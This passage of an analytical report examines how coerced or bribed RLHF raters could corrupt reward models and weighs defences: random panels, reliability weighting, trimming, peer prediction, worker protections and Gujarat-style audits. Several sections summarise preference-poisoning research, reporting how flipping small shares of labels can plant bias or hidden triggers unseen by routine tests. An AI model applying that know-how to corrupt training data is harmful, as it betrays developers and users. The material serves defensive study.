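This measure can counter any of the four demands because it makes refusal less dangerous. It does little against someone who is holding hostages and wants an answer within the hour, which is another reason to impose a waiting period on every release.

Gardner and colleagues recommend positive incentives alongside security controls, and report that insiders who feel supported by their organisation misbehave less. This is only a correlation. Good management might reduce both resentment and misconduct, or loyal employees might judge their employer more kindly. But a support scheme would be worthwhile even if it had no effect on willing wrongdoers, because people who are being threatened need somewhere to get help.

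### What developers protect from insiders

AI developers already use some of these measures to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its controls against theft included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting which programs could run on staff computers. But a contractor who compares answers has no access to the weights, so protecting the weights does not stop someone from dictating that contractor's labels.

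Developers could extend the same approach to feedback data. Someone who alters a large dataset or a reward model's training instructions can affect the finished model without touching its weights. Requiring two people to approve changes like these would add little work, because such changes are much rarer than individual labels.

Vendors are better placed than developers to protect raters, but they have their own reasons for watching them. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company verifies the identities and skills of people who work on its platforms when they join and at regular intervals, citing fraud prevention as a reason. The policy also mentions background checks for workers who opt in.

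### How monitoring can expose raters

Privacy campaigners object that these checks harm the people they are supposed to protect. The Vienna-based group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands on 27 October. noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers.

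According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), noyb alleges that advertising and analytics tools track people while they work, that workers must repeatedly submit to face checks by the verification company Persona, and that Scale left requests for personal data unanswered. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that one tool recorded cursor activity and keyboard input, according to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026). Researchers found as many as 19 trackers and said that someone could use the records to replay a work session.

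Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent, and that its tools prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and ensure accurate pay. The trade in accounts suggests that fraud is a real problem. Regulators had made no finding against Scale by early November.

Outlier also records some workers' screens with a separate tool. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice under which the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on certain projects. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days, but may keep those it selects for an investigation. Workers can refuse, but then cannot do paid sessions on those projects. In the notice, Scale cites its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, rather than consent, as the legal basis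 for this monitoring.

At that rate, someone working five eight-hour days a week would have about 2,400 pictures on file at any time. A picture taken as a rater chooses an answer is evidence of that choice. A manager applying pressure could use it to check that the rater had obeyed, and so could a thief who obtained the files. Scale can also suspend an account or withhold pay after an automatic detection, in severe cases based on a single picture. A threatened rater who behaved strangely could therefore lose their income before anyone asked what was wrong.

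Identity checks create a different danger because they produce a list of people to threaten. Under its 2025 policy, Scale may collect workers' names, addresses, identity documents and selfies, keep facial measurements for up to two years after a person last uses its services, and share names and locations with customers. According to Rijo, Meta is a customer of Scale and has owned 49% of it since June 2025. A rater who needed protection from a client might therefore also need protection from one of the vendor's owners.

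Such information has already leaked. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had left internal documents in Google Docs open to anyone with the link. Some contained contractors' private email addresses, and one listed workers as good performers or suspected cheats. Business Insider found no sign that attackers had used the files, and Scale disabled public sharing. But at ICLR, threats and bribes followed soon after reviewers' names leaked. A list of raters' home addresses and projects would be more useful to a coercer than those names were.

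Vendors can reduce the danger without giving up identity checks. They could keep the result of a face scan and delete the images, have a separate company hold the documents, or store records for less time. If 10,000 people left a vendor every month, a single breach would expose 240,000 former workers with two years of storage, compared with 10,000 with one month.

The vendor cannot delete everything quickly, because the developer needs a protected record linking raters to their labels for as long as it uses the data. Without that record, it couldn't quarantine the right labels after a late report of a threat. It doesn't need pictures of the rater's face or screen. Screen recording is hardest to justify in ordinary comparison work, where a careful coerced rater would look normal on camera anyway. Monitoring who opens the record would protect raters better and would apply to only a few people.

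## The case for spreading each judgment over many raters

Identity checks and monitoring make raters harder to control, but they also create records that can expose raters to new threats. A developer could instead collect judgments for a reward model from hundreds of people and make it impossible to predict who will judge which answers, so that threatening any one of them achieves very little. Victims don't have to send a signal or manage a decoy account, but the approach requires more labels and works only if most raters are free from pressure.

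### How many raters a coercer needs

Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a coercer forces a share f of all labels to favour B. If the coerced raters would otherwise have judged like everyone else, the share of labels for A falls to:

P(A) = 0.7 × (1 − f)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead in the reward model is the logarithm of P(A) / (1 − P(A)). The lead is 0.85 without coercion and drops to 0.24 if the coercer forces 20% of the labels. B moves ahead once the coercer forces more than about 29%. If a majority p of honest labels favor A, this tipping point is 1 − 1/(2p).

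| Honest raters who prefer A | A's lead with no forced labels | A's lead with 5% forced | Forced share that puts B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.77 | 44% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 29% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 17% |
| 52% | 0.08 | −0.02 | 4% |

If 1,000 raters each supply one label, reversing a 70% preference takes 286 coerced raters, while reversing a 52% preference takes 39. Threatening so many people risks exposure. If each victim independently has a 5% chance of reporting the threat, there is a 14% chance that all 39 keep quiet and less than a one-in-a-million chance that all 286 do.

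Reversing the verdict on one evenly matched pair of answers does little harm, because honest raters hardly preferred either one. But someone who coerces raters could push many close comparisons in the same direction, for example towards one company's answers, and so train a consistent bias into the reward model.

### What secret random assignment adds

Few comparisons receive close to 1,000 labels. A developer might collect three or five and take the majority. A coercer who knows which three people will judge a comparison can decide it by controlling two of them. If the vendor draws the raters at random and keeps the draw secret, the coercer needs to control about half the workforce to have an even chance of controlling the majority. If the coercer controls a share c of the workforce, the chance of controlling at least two of three raters is 3c²(1 − c) + c³.

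| Share of raters controlled | One rater per comparison | Three raters | Five raters | Eleven raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

Extra raters therefore help a great deal when control is rare and much less when it is common.

The table understates the coercer's influence, because honest raters disagree and some will support the coercer's choice anyway. If the coercer wants B and 70% of honest raters prefer A, a panel of three honest raters picks B 22% of the time. With one controlled rater on the panel, B wins 51% of the time. Controlling 5% of the workforce raises B's overall chance of winning from 22% to 26%, a much larger change than the table's 0.7% suggests.

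The developer can ask two raters and bring in a third only if they disagree, which always gives the same verdict as a majority of three. At the 63% agreement rate in Anthropic's early project, this takes an average of 2.37 labels per comparison instead of three. It also avoids having a single adjudicator settle all the disputes. The third rater shouldn't know that their label is the deciding one.

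Random assignment offers little protection when few people can do the work. If only four specialists can judge a topic and three of them sit on each panel, a coercer who controls one specialist has a rater on 75% of the panels. Keeping assignments secret also doesn't prevent a coercer from giving a standing order, such as "always favour this company", which a rater can follow without knowing the tasks in advance.

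### How corrupted labels change a model

Researchers have deliberately altered labels to test how much corruption a model can tolerate. In an early test in 2023, Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a model's answers longer, which could raise customers' bills (*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*). The resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on the original data for 73% of test prompts. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell by only one percentage point, so a routine safety test could easily have missed the change. When they reversed only 1% of the labels, the answers did not become longer overall.

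Some later attacks needed less corrupted data. According to *SAFER* (2025), researchers in 2024 planted harmful hidden triggers using poisoned data that made up 0.5% of a dataset, and others manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add many false comparisons to mislead a model.

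The low percentages apply more to insiders with access to a whole dataset than to outsiders who control a few raters. Although one person could produce 300 labels, or 0.3% of a dataset of 100,000, a coerced rater can falsify only the tasks they receive, whereas the most efficient attacks choose which labels to change. Wang and colleagues also used a reward model trained on clean data to choose labels, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would struggle to obtain such a model.

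Corruption is harder to notice when it is concentrated on one topic. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a corrupted training platform that reversed labels about hate speech. Reversing a quarter of these labels lowered one reward model's overall accuracy by about one percentage point and another's by about two. Reversing all of them lowered overall accuracy only from 66.7% to 63.4% in one model and from 65.7% to 59.1% in the other. Developers should therefore test accuracy separately for each sensitive topic.

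Assigning raters at random makes it hard for a coercer to control the labels on a topic, because controlling a quarter of them would require coercing about a quarter of the workforce. But spreading judgments over more people does not protect against a corrupted platform, which changes the labels after the raters have finished.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

A simple majority gives a careful rater and a careless one the same influence. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to estimate people's reliability without knowing the correct answers:

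1. Start with a provisional answer to each comparison, such as the majority's choice.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each possible label when the provisional answer is A, B or a tie.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

If a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A and two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the reliable rater outvotes the other two. A rater who chooses at random between two answers has no influence, so weighting raters by accuracy is a good defence against a coercer who demands random labels.

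Weighting raters by their estimated reliability can backfire when a coercer dictates only a few labels. A rater who is accurate on everything else earns a high reliability score, which gives their forced labels extra weight. For example, if votes are weighted by the log-odds of each rater's accuracy, one rater who scores 90% and is forced to choose B falsely will tie with two colleagues who score 75% and choose A. Under a simple majority, A would have won.

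In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) combined this method with a training rule that gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. They tested it on two public datasets with several labels per comparison. On one, a Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some other combinations of model and training method improved much more. None of the raters is known to have been under pressure, so these results concern ordinary inconsistency.

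The method also treated more comparisons as ties, 29% instead of 12% in the first dataset, and left them out of training. Excluding ties may be sensible when honest raters are unsure, but it would let a coercer remove an unwelcome verdict by creating enough disagreement.

Reliability weighting needs several labels per comparison, which very few public datasets have, and a way to tell which labels came from the same rater. The second dataset didn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a rough substitute. A stable code for each rater would work better, but it rules out shuffling labels to hide signature patterns.

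### Medians and trimming

When raters give scores, a developer can limit the effect of extreme ones. Suppose seven raters score an answer 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and a coercer makes the two who chose 8 enter 1 instead. The average falls from 7 to 5, but the median, or middle score, falls only to 6. A trimmed average that drops the two highest and two lowest scores falls to 6.3. When raters instead choose between two answers, the median is the majority choice, so it adds no protection.

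Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the median to whole reward models. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. It also allows for uncertainty in those estimates by training for the worst plausible case.

Researchers have tried to make training strategyproof, meaning that raters cannot get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In existing methods, one rater can gain enormous influence by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about. In the worst case, this makes the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. Under a strategyproof method, a coercer who controlled one rater could do no better than have that rater report the coercer's own preferences without exaggeration.

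Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable benefit to the group. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Their median method avoids this limit because it is only approximately strategyproof and relies on extra assumptions about the data and the available models. The strategyproofness guarantee concerns what a rater wants from the finished model, so it gives a frightened rater no reason to defy a threat.

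Another approach is to remove some of the comparisons. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on labels without a separate reward model. They calculate how much each comparison would affect training if someone reversed its label, then remove those with the largest potential effect, without trying to work out which labels are false.

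They reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset with 160,000 training comparisons, as a deliberately severe test. They measured the distance between the resulting model's probabilities and those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the reversed labels were on the most influential comparisons, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen goal, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, compared with a version that had the same other safeguards but no trimming.

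Trimming also throws away honest labels on influential comparisons, and with smaller attacks this loss can outweigh the benefit. The developer must set an upper limit on the number of false labels, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. The guarantees cover only a simple class of models, and Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for more complex ones.

A developer can also correct for false labels instead of deleting comparisons. Earlier methods assumed that every label had the same chance of being reversed, while *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets that chance vary between comparisons. A varying chance is closer to coercion, which would target particular subjects and push in one direction. In the example with 20% forced labels, the coercer changes 14% of all labels from A to B, and the share for A falls from 70% to 56%. A developer who correctly estimated that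 14% of labels were false, but assumed they were reversed at random, would restore the share only to 58%.

### Paying for truthful labels without an answer key

Developers could also set raters' pay so that honest labels earn more. Gold questions do this where someone knows the right answer, but *How Humans Help LLMs* emphasises that raters often differ for legitimate reasons. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, instead scores each rater by comparing their labels with another rater's.

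The simplest version, output agreement, pays raters whenever their labels match. Two raters who check answers for safety might each honestly mark 90% as safe and agree with each other 90% of the time. If one of them instead marked every answer safe without reading it, that rater would still match the other 90% of the time and earn the same pay.

A later version, correlated agreement, subtracts the matches that would happen anyway. It estimates these by comparing one rater's label on one answer with the colleague's label on a different answer. The two honest raters would match 90% of the time on the same answer and 82% of the time on different answers, so each scores 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. The rater who marks everything safe matches 90% of the time in both cases and scores zero.

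*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that peer prediction schemes, which score a rater against a colleague's answers, usually guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score if the colleague is honest too. A company that pays a bonus only above a certain score can break this guarantee, because a rater may prefer a dishonest strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of reaching the threshold. The paper proposes a scheme for two-way choices that avoids this problem under a mild assumption about how raters' judgments relate.

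Raters may also earn more by coordinating their answers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that dishonest arrangements often pay everyone more than honesty. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, saw this in an online game, where players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Without peer prediction, most players told the truth.

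*Paying for the Truth* reports a more encouraging field experiment, which was also closer to the problem of pressure. Researchers asked farmers to report on their neighbours and used the reports to award cash prizes. Farmers who weren't paid for accuracy lied to help relatives and friends. Paying them through peer prediction made their reports more accurate, by about as much as paying them based on later checks. Money can therefore counteract some social pressure, but wanting to help a relative is very different from having to protect one's family from a threat.

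The payments would also have to be large to deter bribery. If a vendor pays a rater ten cents for each label that matches a colleague's, and 90% of colleagues would choose A, falsely choosing B lowers the rater's expected payment from nine cents to one. A bribe of more than eight cents would leave the rater better off.

Some schemes account for hostile participants. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) finds that correlated agreement can keep honesty worthwhile if fewer than half the participants are hostile and the honest ones are as accurate as possible. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang designed payments for crowds that include colluding saboteurs (*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*). These schemes preserve incentives for people who are still free to respond to them, but they don't remove the threat against anyone who is being coerced.

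Trusted checks, such as independent back-checks on a sample, may help more. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied a crowd in which an unknown group rates reliably and the rest may do anything, including act maliciously. They proved that a manager who evaluates a small number of items themselves can still pick out almost all the good items with few mistakes. The number of items the manager must check doesn't grow with the size of the crowd.

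### Pressure on many raters at once

The case for using many raters assumes that most of them are independent of the coercer and of one another. A manager can break this assumption with one message to the whole team. Suppose a manager controls one team that makes up 5% of the workforce. If the three raters for a comparison are drawn at random from the whole workforce, the chance that the manager controls a majority is about 0.7%. If all three are drawn from a single randomly chosen team of that size, the chance is 5%. Each comparison should therefore go to raters from different teams and, where possible, different vendors.

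Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a framework for influences that raters share. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions may lead raters to favour certain kinds of answer, such as immediate emotional reassurance, but present no direct evidence that this has happened in RLHF. Their mathematics also applies when the shared influence is a manager's demand.

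If an influence affects a share f of labels and changes the probability that each of those labels favours A by δ, the overall probability of favouring A changes by f × δ. For example, if an influence affects 20% of labels and raises their chance of favouring A by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% for A. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce this shift, even if every rater decided independently.

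Training can then magnify the shift. A 53% preference for A makes its score in the reward model 0.12 higher than B's. Developers usually limit how far training may move a language model from its starting point, and the effect of this lead depends on the strength of the limit, λ. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, those odds are about 3.3 times what they would have been without the shift.

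Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If n raters work in one group and ρ measures how strongly their judgments move together, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, their effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, a group of 200 counts as only 9.6 independent raters, and five such groups count as 48. The margin of error on an even split would be about ±14 percentage points, compared with ±3 for 1,000 independent raters. A ±14-point margin would be far too wide to reveal a three-point shift. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured ρ among RLHF raters.

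The formula suggests that a developer should recruit more groups rather than enlarge existing ones. With ρ = 0.1, a single group would never count as more than ten independent raters, however large it was. The same 1,000 raters divided into 50 separate groups of 20 would count as 345. This works only if the groups don't share a source of pressure, such as a client that presses every vendor.

Developers could look for pressure that affects many raters at once by giving random samples of the same comparisons to several vendors. A sudden change in one vendor's ratings, especially after a new instruction or a change of manager, would justify an investigation. This method would not reveal an influence that reaches every vendor equally, such as an AI whose answers sway all raters.

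### When filters remove honest raters

Developers often remove raters whose labels look unreliable, but this can change the result as much as an attack would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harmfulness flipped, and the group's judgment became stricter. The more consistent half of the raters had rated content as 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

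Ghafouri and colleagues describe the raters they removed as inconsistent rather than dissenting, and they leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. In the harmfulness dataset, the typical rater gave clearly different scores to more than a third of the pairs of similar prompts they judged. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of this inconsistency, so a vendor could not have avoided the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

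Filters based on agreement threaten dissent more directly than filters based on consistency. A rater with stable minority views can pass a consistency test, but reliability weighting treats their disagreement as error. If such a rater differs from the consensus on a third of comparisons, their estimated accuracy is 67%, and each of their labels counts less than a third as much as a label from a rater who scores 90%.

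Filters may remove inconsistent or dissenting raters more often than coerced ones. If 5% of raters are coerced but otherwise careful, and a filter removes a fifth of the honest raters and none of the coerced ones, the coerced share rises to 6.2%. Instead of removing the raters a filter flags, a developer could use the filter to decide where to collect more labels. It would calculate each verdict with and without the flagged raters, and send any comparison whose verdict changed to a new random panel.

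## The case for protecting raters' pay, jobs and independence

Using many raters gives little protection if one company can stop all of them from working. Data workers' unions and labour researchers therefore see whoever can cut off a rater's work as the most immediate source of pressure. They argue that people who can't afford to lose a week's pay are the easiest for anyone to threaten or bribe. Their main remedies are steady pay and contracts that a manager can't end because a rater gave an unwelcome answer.

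### What workers' organisations argue

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity set out the American version of this view in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025. AWU-CWA is the part of the Communications Workers of America that organises Google's staff and contractors. The two groups want data workers to be able to bargain collectively without fear of breaking a nondisclosure agreement. They also argue that AI systems would be safer if companies treated these workers as skilled.

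Kenyan workers launched the Data Labelers Association in February 2025. Its president, Joan Kinyua, says in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the workers had "nobody to report the challenges to". In *Organizing Across Borders*, she says the association grew out of regular meetings where people who feared retaliation could speak freely.

SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, puts the responsibility on AI developers. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) argues that labelling vendors depend on a few large clients that can easily switch vendors. A single client sometimes provides up to 48% of a vendor's revenue. The Data Workers' Inquiry, an international research project, lets data workers choose the questions and investigate their own workplaces.

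These groups, and a survey reported in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), supply most of the evidence.

| Study | Who took part | How researchers reached them |
|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 American data workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews | Social media and worker networks |
| WageIndicator | 57 Kenyan data workers | The Data Labelers Association's own channels, during mass layoffs |
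| Data Workers' Inquiry | 19 data workers from six countries, with their colleagues | The workers did the research themselves |
| SOMO | No survey | Public documents and companies' replies |

None of these is a random sample, so the percentages below describe only the people who answered. People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer a union's survey, although frightened workers may avoid it.

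### Time limits, suspensions and silence

In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. One rater described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Another remembered a manager telling a team, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job."

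*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes similar conditions in Brazil, where people checked facts for Meta through the vendor Appen. They had to judge 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, for about $3.50. Some used ChatGPT to keep up. A rater who does this records a model's judgment instead of their own, so a developer has good reason to forbid it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for it. But a very short time limit encourages raters to use a model anyway.

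Many workers lose access without learning why. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 31% of respondents had been suspended, although their text calls this "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88% received no pay while suspended. Only 14% of all respondents thought their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, received what looked like an automated reply when they asked about a suspension. The worker regained access three months later, after a manager they knew intervened.

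Workers across whole regions can also lose access. In March 2024 Remotasks, another Scale platform, closed thousands of accounts in African countries, as a former worker documented for the Data Workers' Inquiry. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, members of the association complain of sudden deactivations that they cannot appeal.

Secrecy agreements make it harder to challenge such decisions. According to Dias, workers often have to sign one when they accept a task, and may never learn who the client is. One of Appen's terms pages forbids them from discussing confidential information in outside groups or chats. A rater ordered to favour one company's model may therefore be unable to ask colleagues whether they received the same order. Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* argues that these agreements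 both silence workers and protect the client from responsibility. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association is campaigning against the harshest of them.

Retaliation is harder to establish. SOMO reports that American raters working for Appen on Google's AI won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with an ordinary search for cheaper labour. Whatever the motive, other vendors could conclude that they may lose a client if their workers organise.

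The Kenyan survey took place after Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of about $200 from their main platform or employer, and women earned somewhat less. At that rate, a briber could offer 39 raters a month's pay for about $7,800. That many raters would be enough to reverse a 52% preference among 1,000 people.

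These studies show that managers can punish an unwelcome label without explanation, and that many raters could not afford to lose the income. Most of the findings are not examples of pressure in the strict sense, because a manager who demands speed usually doesn't care which answer the rater chooses. The studies also don't report how many raters changed a label to keep their job.

### What the companies say

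Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling. Scale AI said platforms like its own let people work when and as much as they choose. The American survey partly supports Scale's point, since respondents valued flexible hours and remote work, and some had disabilities or caring duties that ruled out other jobs. People in that position may also find it especially hard to leave.

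Google has adopted guidelines for buying data work ethically. Microsoft's own human rights assessment identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks. SOMO objects that outsiders cannot tell whether such policies work, because the companies disclose so little about their vendors.

### Pressure through the instructions

A client can also change labels without threatening anyone, by rewriting the guide that tells raters what a good answer is. Reversing a 70% preference by coercion requires controlling 286 of 1,000 raters, while one new sentence in the guide reaches all of them.

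Raters need a guide, because without one each would apply a different standard. It is proper to have them score a digital assistant's replies on qualities such as truthfulness and harmfulness, as in the leaked 170-page guide that Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes.

A 2025 dispute over another set of Apple's guidelines is less straightforward. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* recounts that Politico obtained instructions for about 200 people who worked on Apple's AI at the Barcelona office of a contractor, TransPerfect. Politico compared a 2024 guide with one that Apple issued in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The new guide added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and Gaza to a list of sensitive topics, dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", and called for closer attention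 to answers about Trump's supporters and about Apple itself. It did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards Trump.

MobileSyrup (2025) pointed out that Trump had campaigned or acted on several of these topics. Apple said claims that it had shifted its policy were "completely false", but did not deny the specific edits. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* also rejected the political interpretation. The guides are good evidence that a client changed how raters should treat political subjects, but they are not evidence that a government asked for the change.

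A government can also set such terms openly. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that could distort a model's answers. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to rewrite its guide to fit these principles for raters who may never hear of the order.

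A general rule counts as legitimate direction and an order to favour one company as pressure, but some messages are harder to classify.

| Message to raters | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| "Mark down dangerous medical advice." | Direction |
| "Treat vaccines as a sensitive topic." | Direction, even if the motive is political, but the developer should not present the labels as independent public opinion |
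| "If you lack the expertise, rate the parts you understand." | Direction, but it makes each label weaker evidence. Google adopted a rule like this in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| "Work faster or lose the project." | A threat that may make labels less accurate without favouring either answer |
| "The client's model has to win this round." | Pressure |

A developer can measure the effect of a disputed rule by giving half its raters the old guide and half the new one for a week. With 1,000 labels under each version, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about six percentage points. It should also record which version of the guide was used for each label, so auditors can see which rule the rater was following. Raters who disagree with a rule could apply it and record their own judgment separately.

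### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence changes what people report comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported honestly risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

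Their sample contained 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant could not replace them.
2. **Fixed pay.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever they reported. Under the old system plants paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
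3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups. The table includes one air pollutant, suspended particles, for which auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

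| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

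The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

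The experiment cannot show which part of the package worked, because every plant in the new system received all of it. Some weaker evidence points to the bonus, since reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise back-check there, which suggests that checks had their own effect. Higher income alone doesn't explain the results, since audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in both.

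Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Without random assignment, for example, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor, and without checks it could secretly pay an auditor. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### Applying the Gujarat system to raters

The comparison fits best when raters evaluate a model before its release. Like the factory, the developer then wants a favourable result and pays the people who give it. An outside body would have to choose the raters, pay them from a common fund and order the back-checks. No such body exists for most evaluations of AI models, whereas Gujarat already had a regulator that could punish factories.

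In ordinary training the developer usually wants accurate labels, so it could take the regulator's role towards its vendors. It could assign comparisons to vendors at random, pay them the same whichever answer their raters prefer, and have another vendor relabel a sample.

Back-checks are harder to interpret for labels than for pollution, because honest raters disagree. Suppose two honest raters agree 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's early project, and a coercer makes one of them reverse a tenth of their labels. Their agreement rate would drop only to 60.4%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 2,700 back-checks of one person. Checking whole teams is more practical. If a team chose the client's model in 55% of comparisons and independent raters chose it in 50% of the same comparisons, about 1,200 back-checks would detect the difference four times out of five.

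Paying raters a fixed bonus for matching the back-check would be riskier than in Gujarat, since it could penalize honest minority opinions. Random assignment and pay that doesn't depend on the verdict are easier to apply to AI feedback.

Higher pay on its own has mixed effects. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospitals in Buenos Aires, where better wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. To be deterred from taking bribes, a worker needs something to lose and some chance of losing it. Suppose a rater's job pays $100 a month more than the next best one, and checks would expose a bribed rater one time in five. If the rater expects to stay for a year, taking a bribe risks an average loss of $240. If the project will probably end in two weeks, the average loss is about $10.

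But a valuable job also gives more power to a manager who can end it at will. The same rater would lose $1,200 by refusing an improper order. Better pay therefore needs to come with protection against arbitrary dismissal, including a stated reason for the dismissal and a right to appeal to someone outside the project.

### What the law offers

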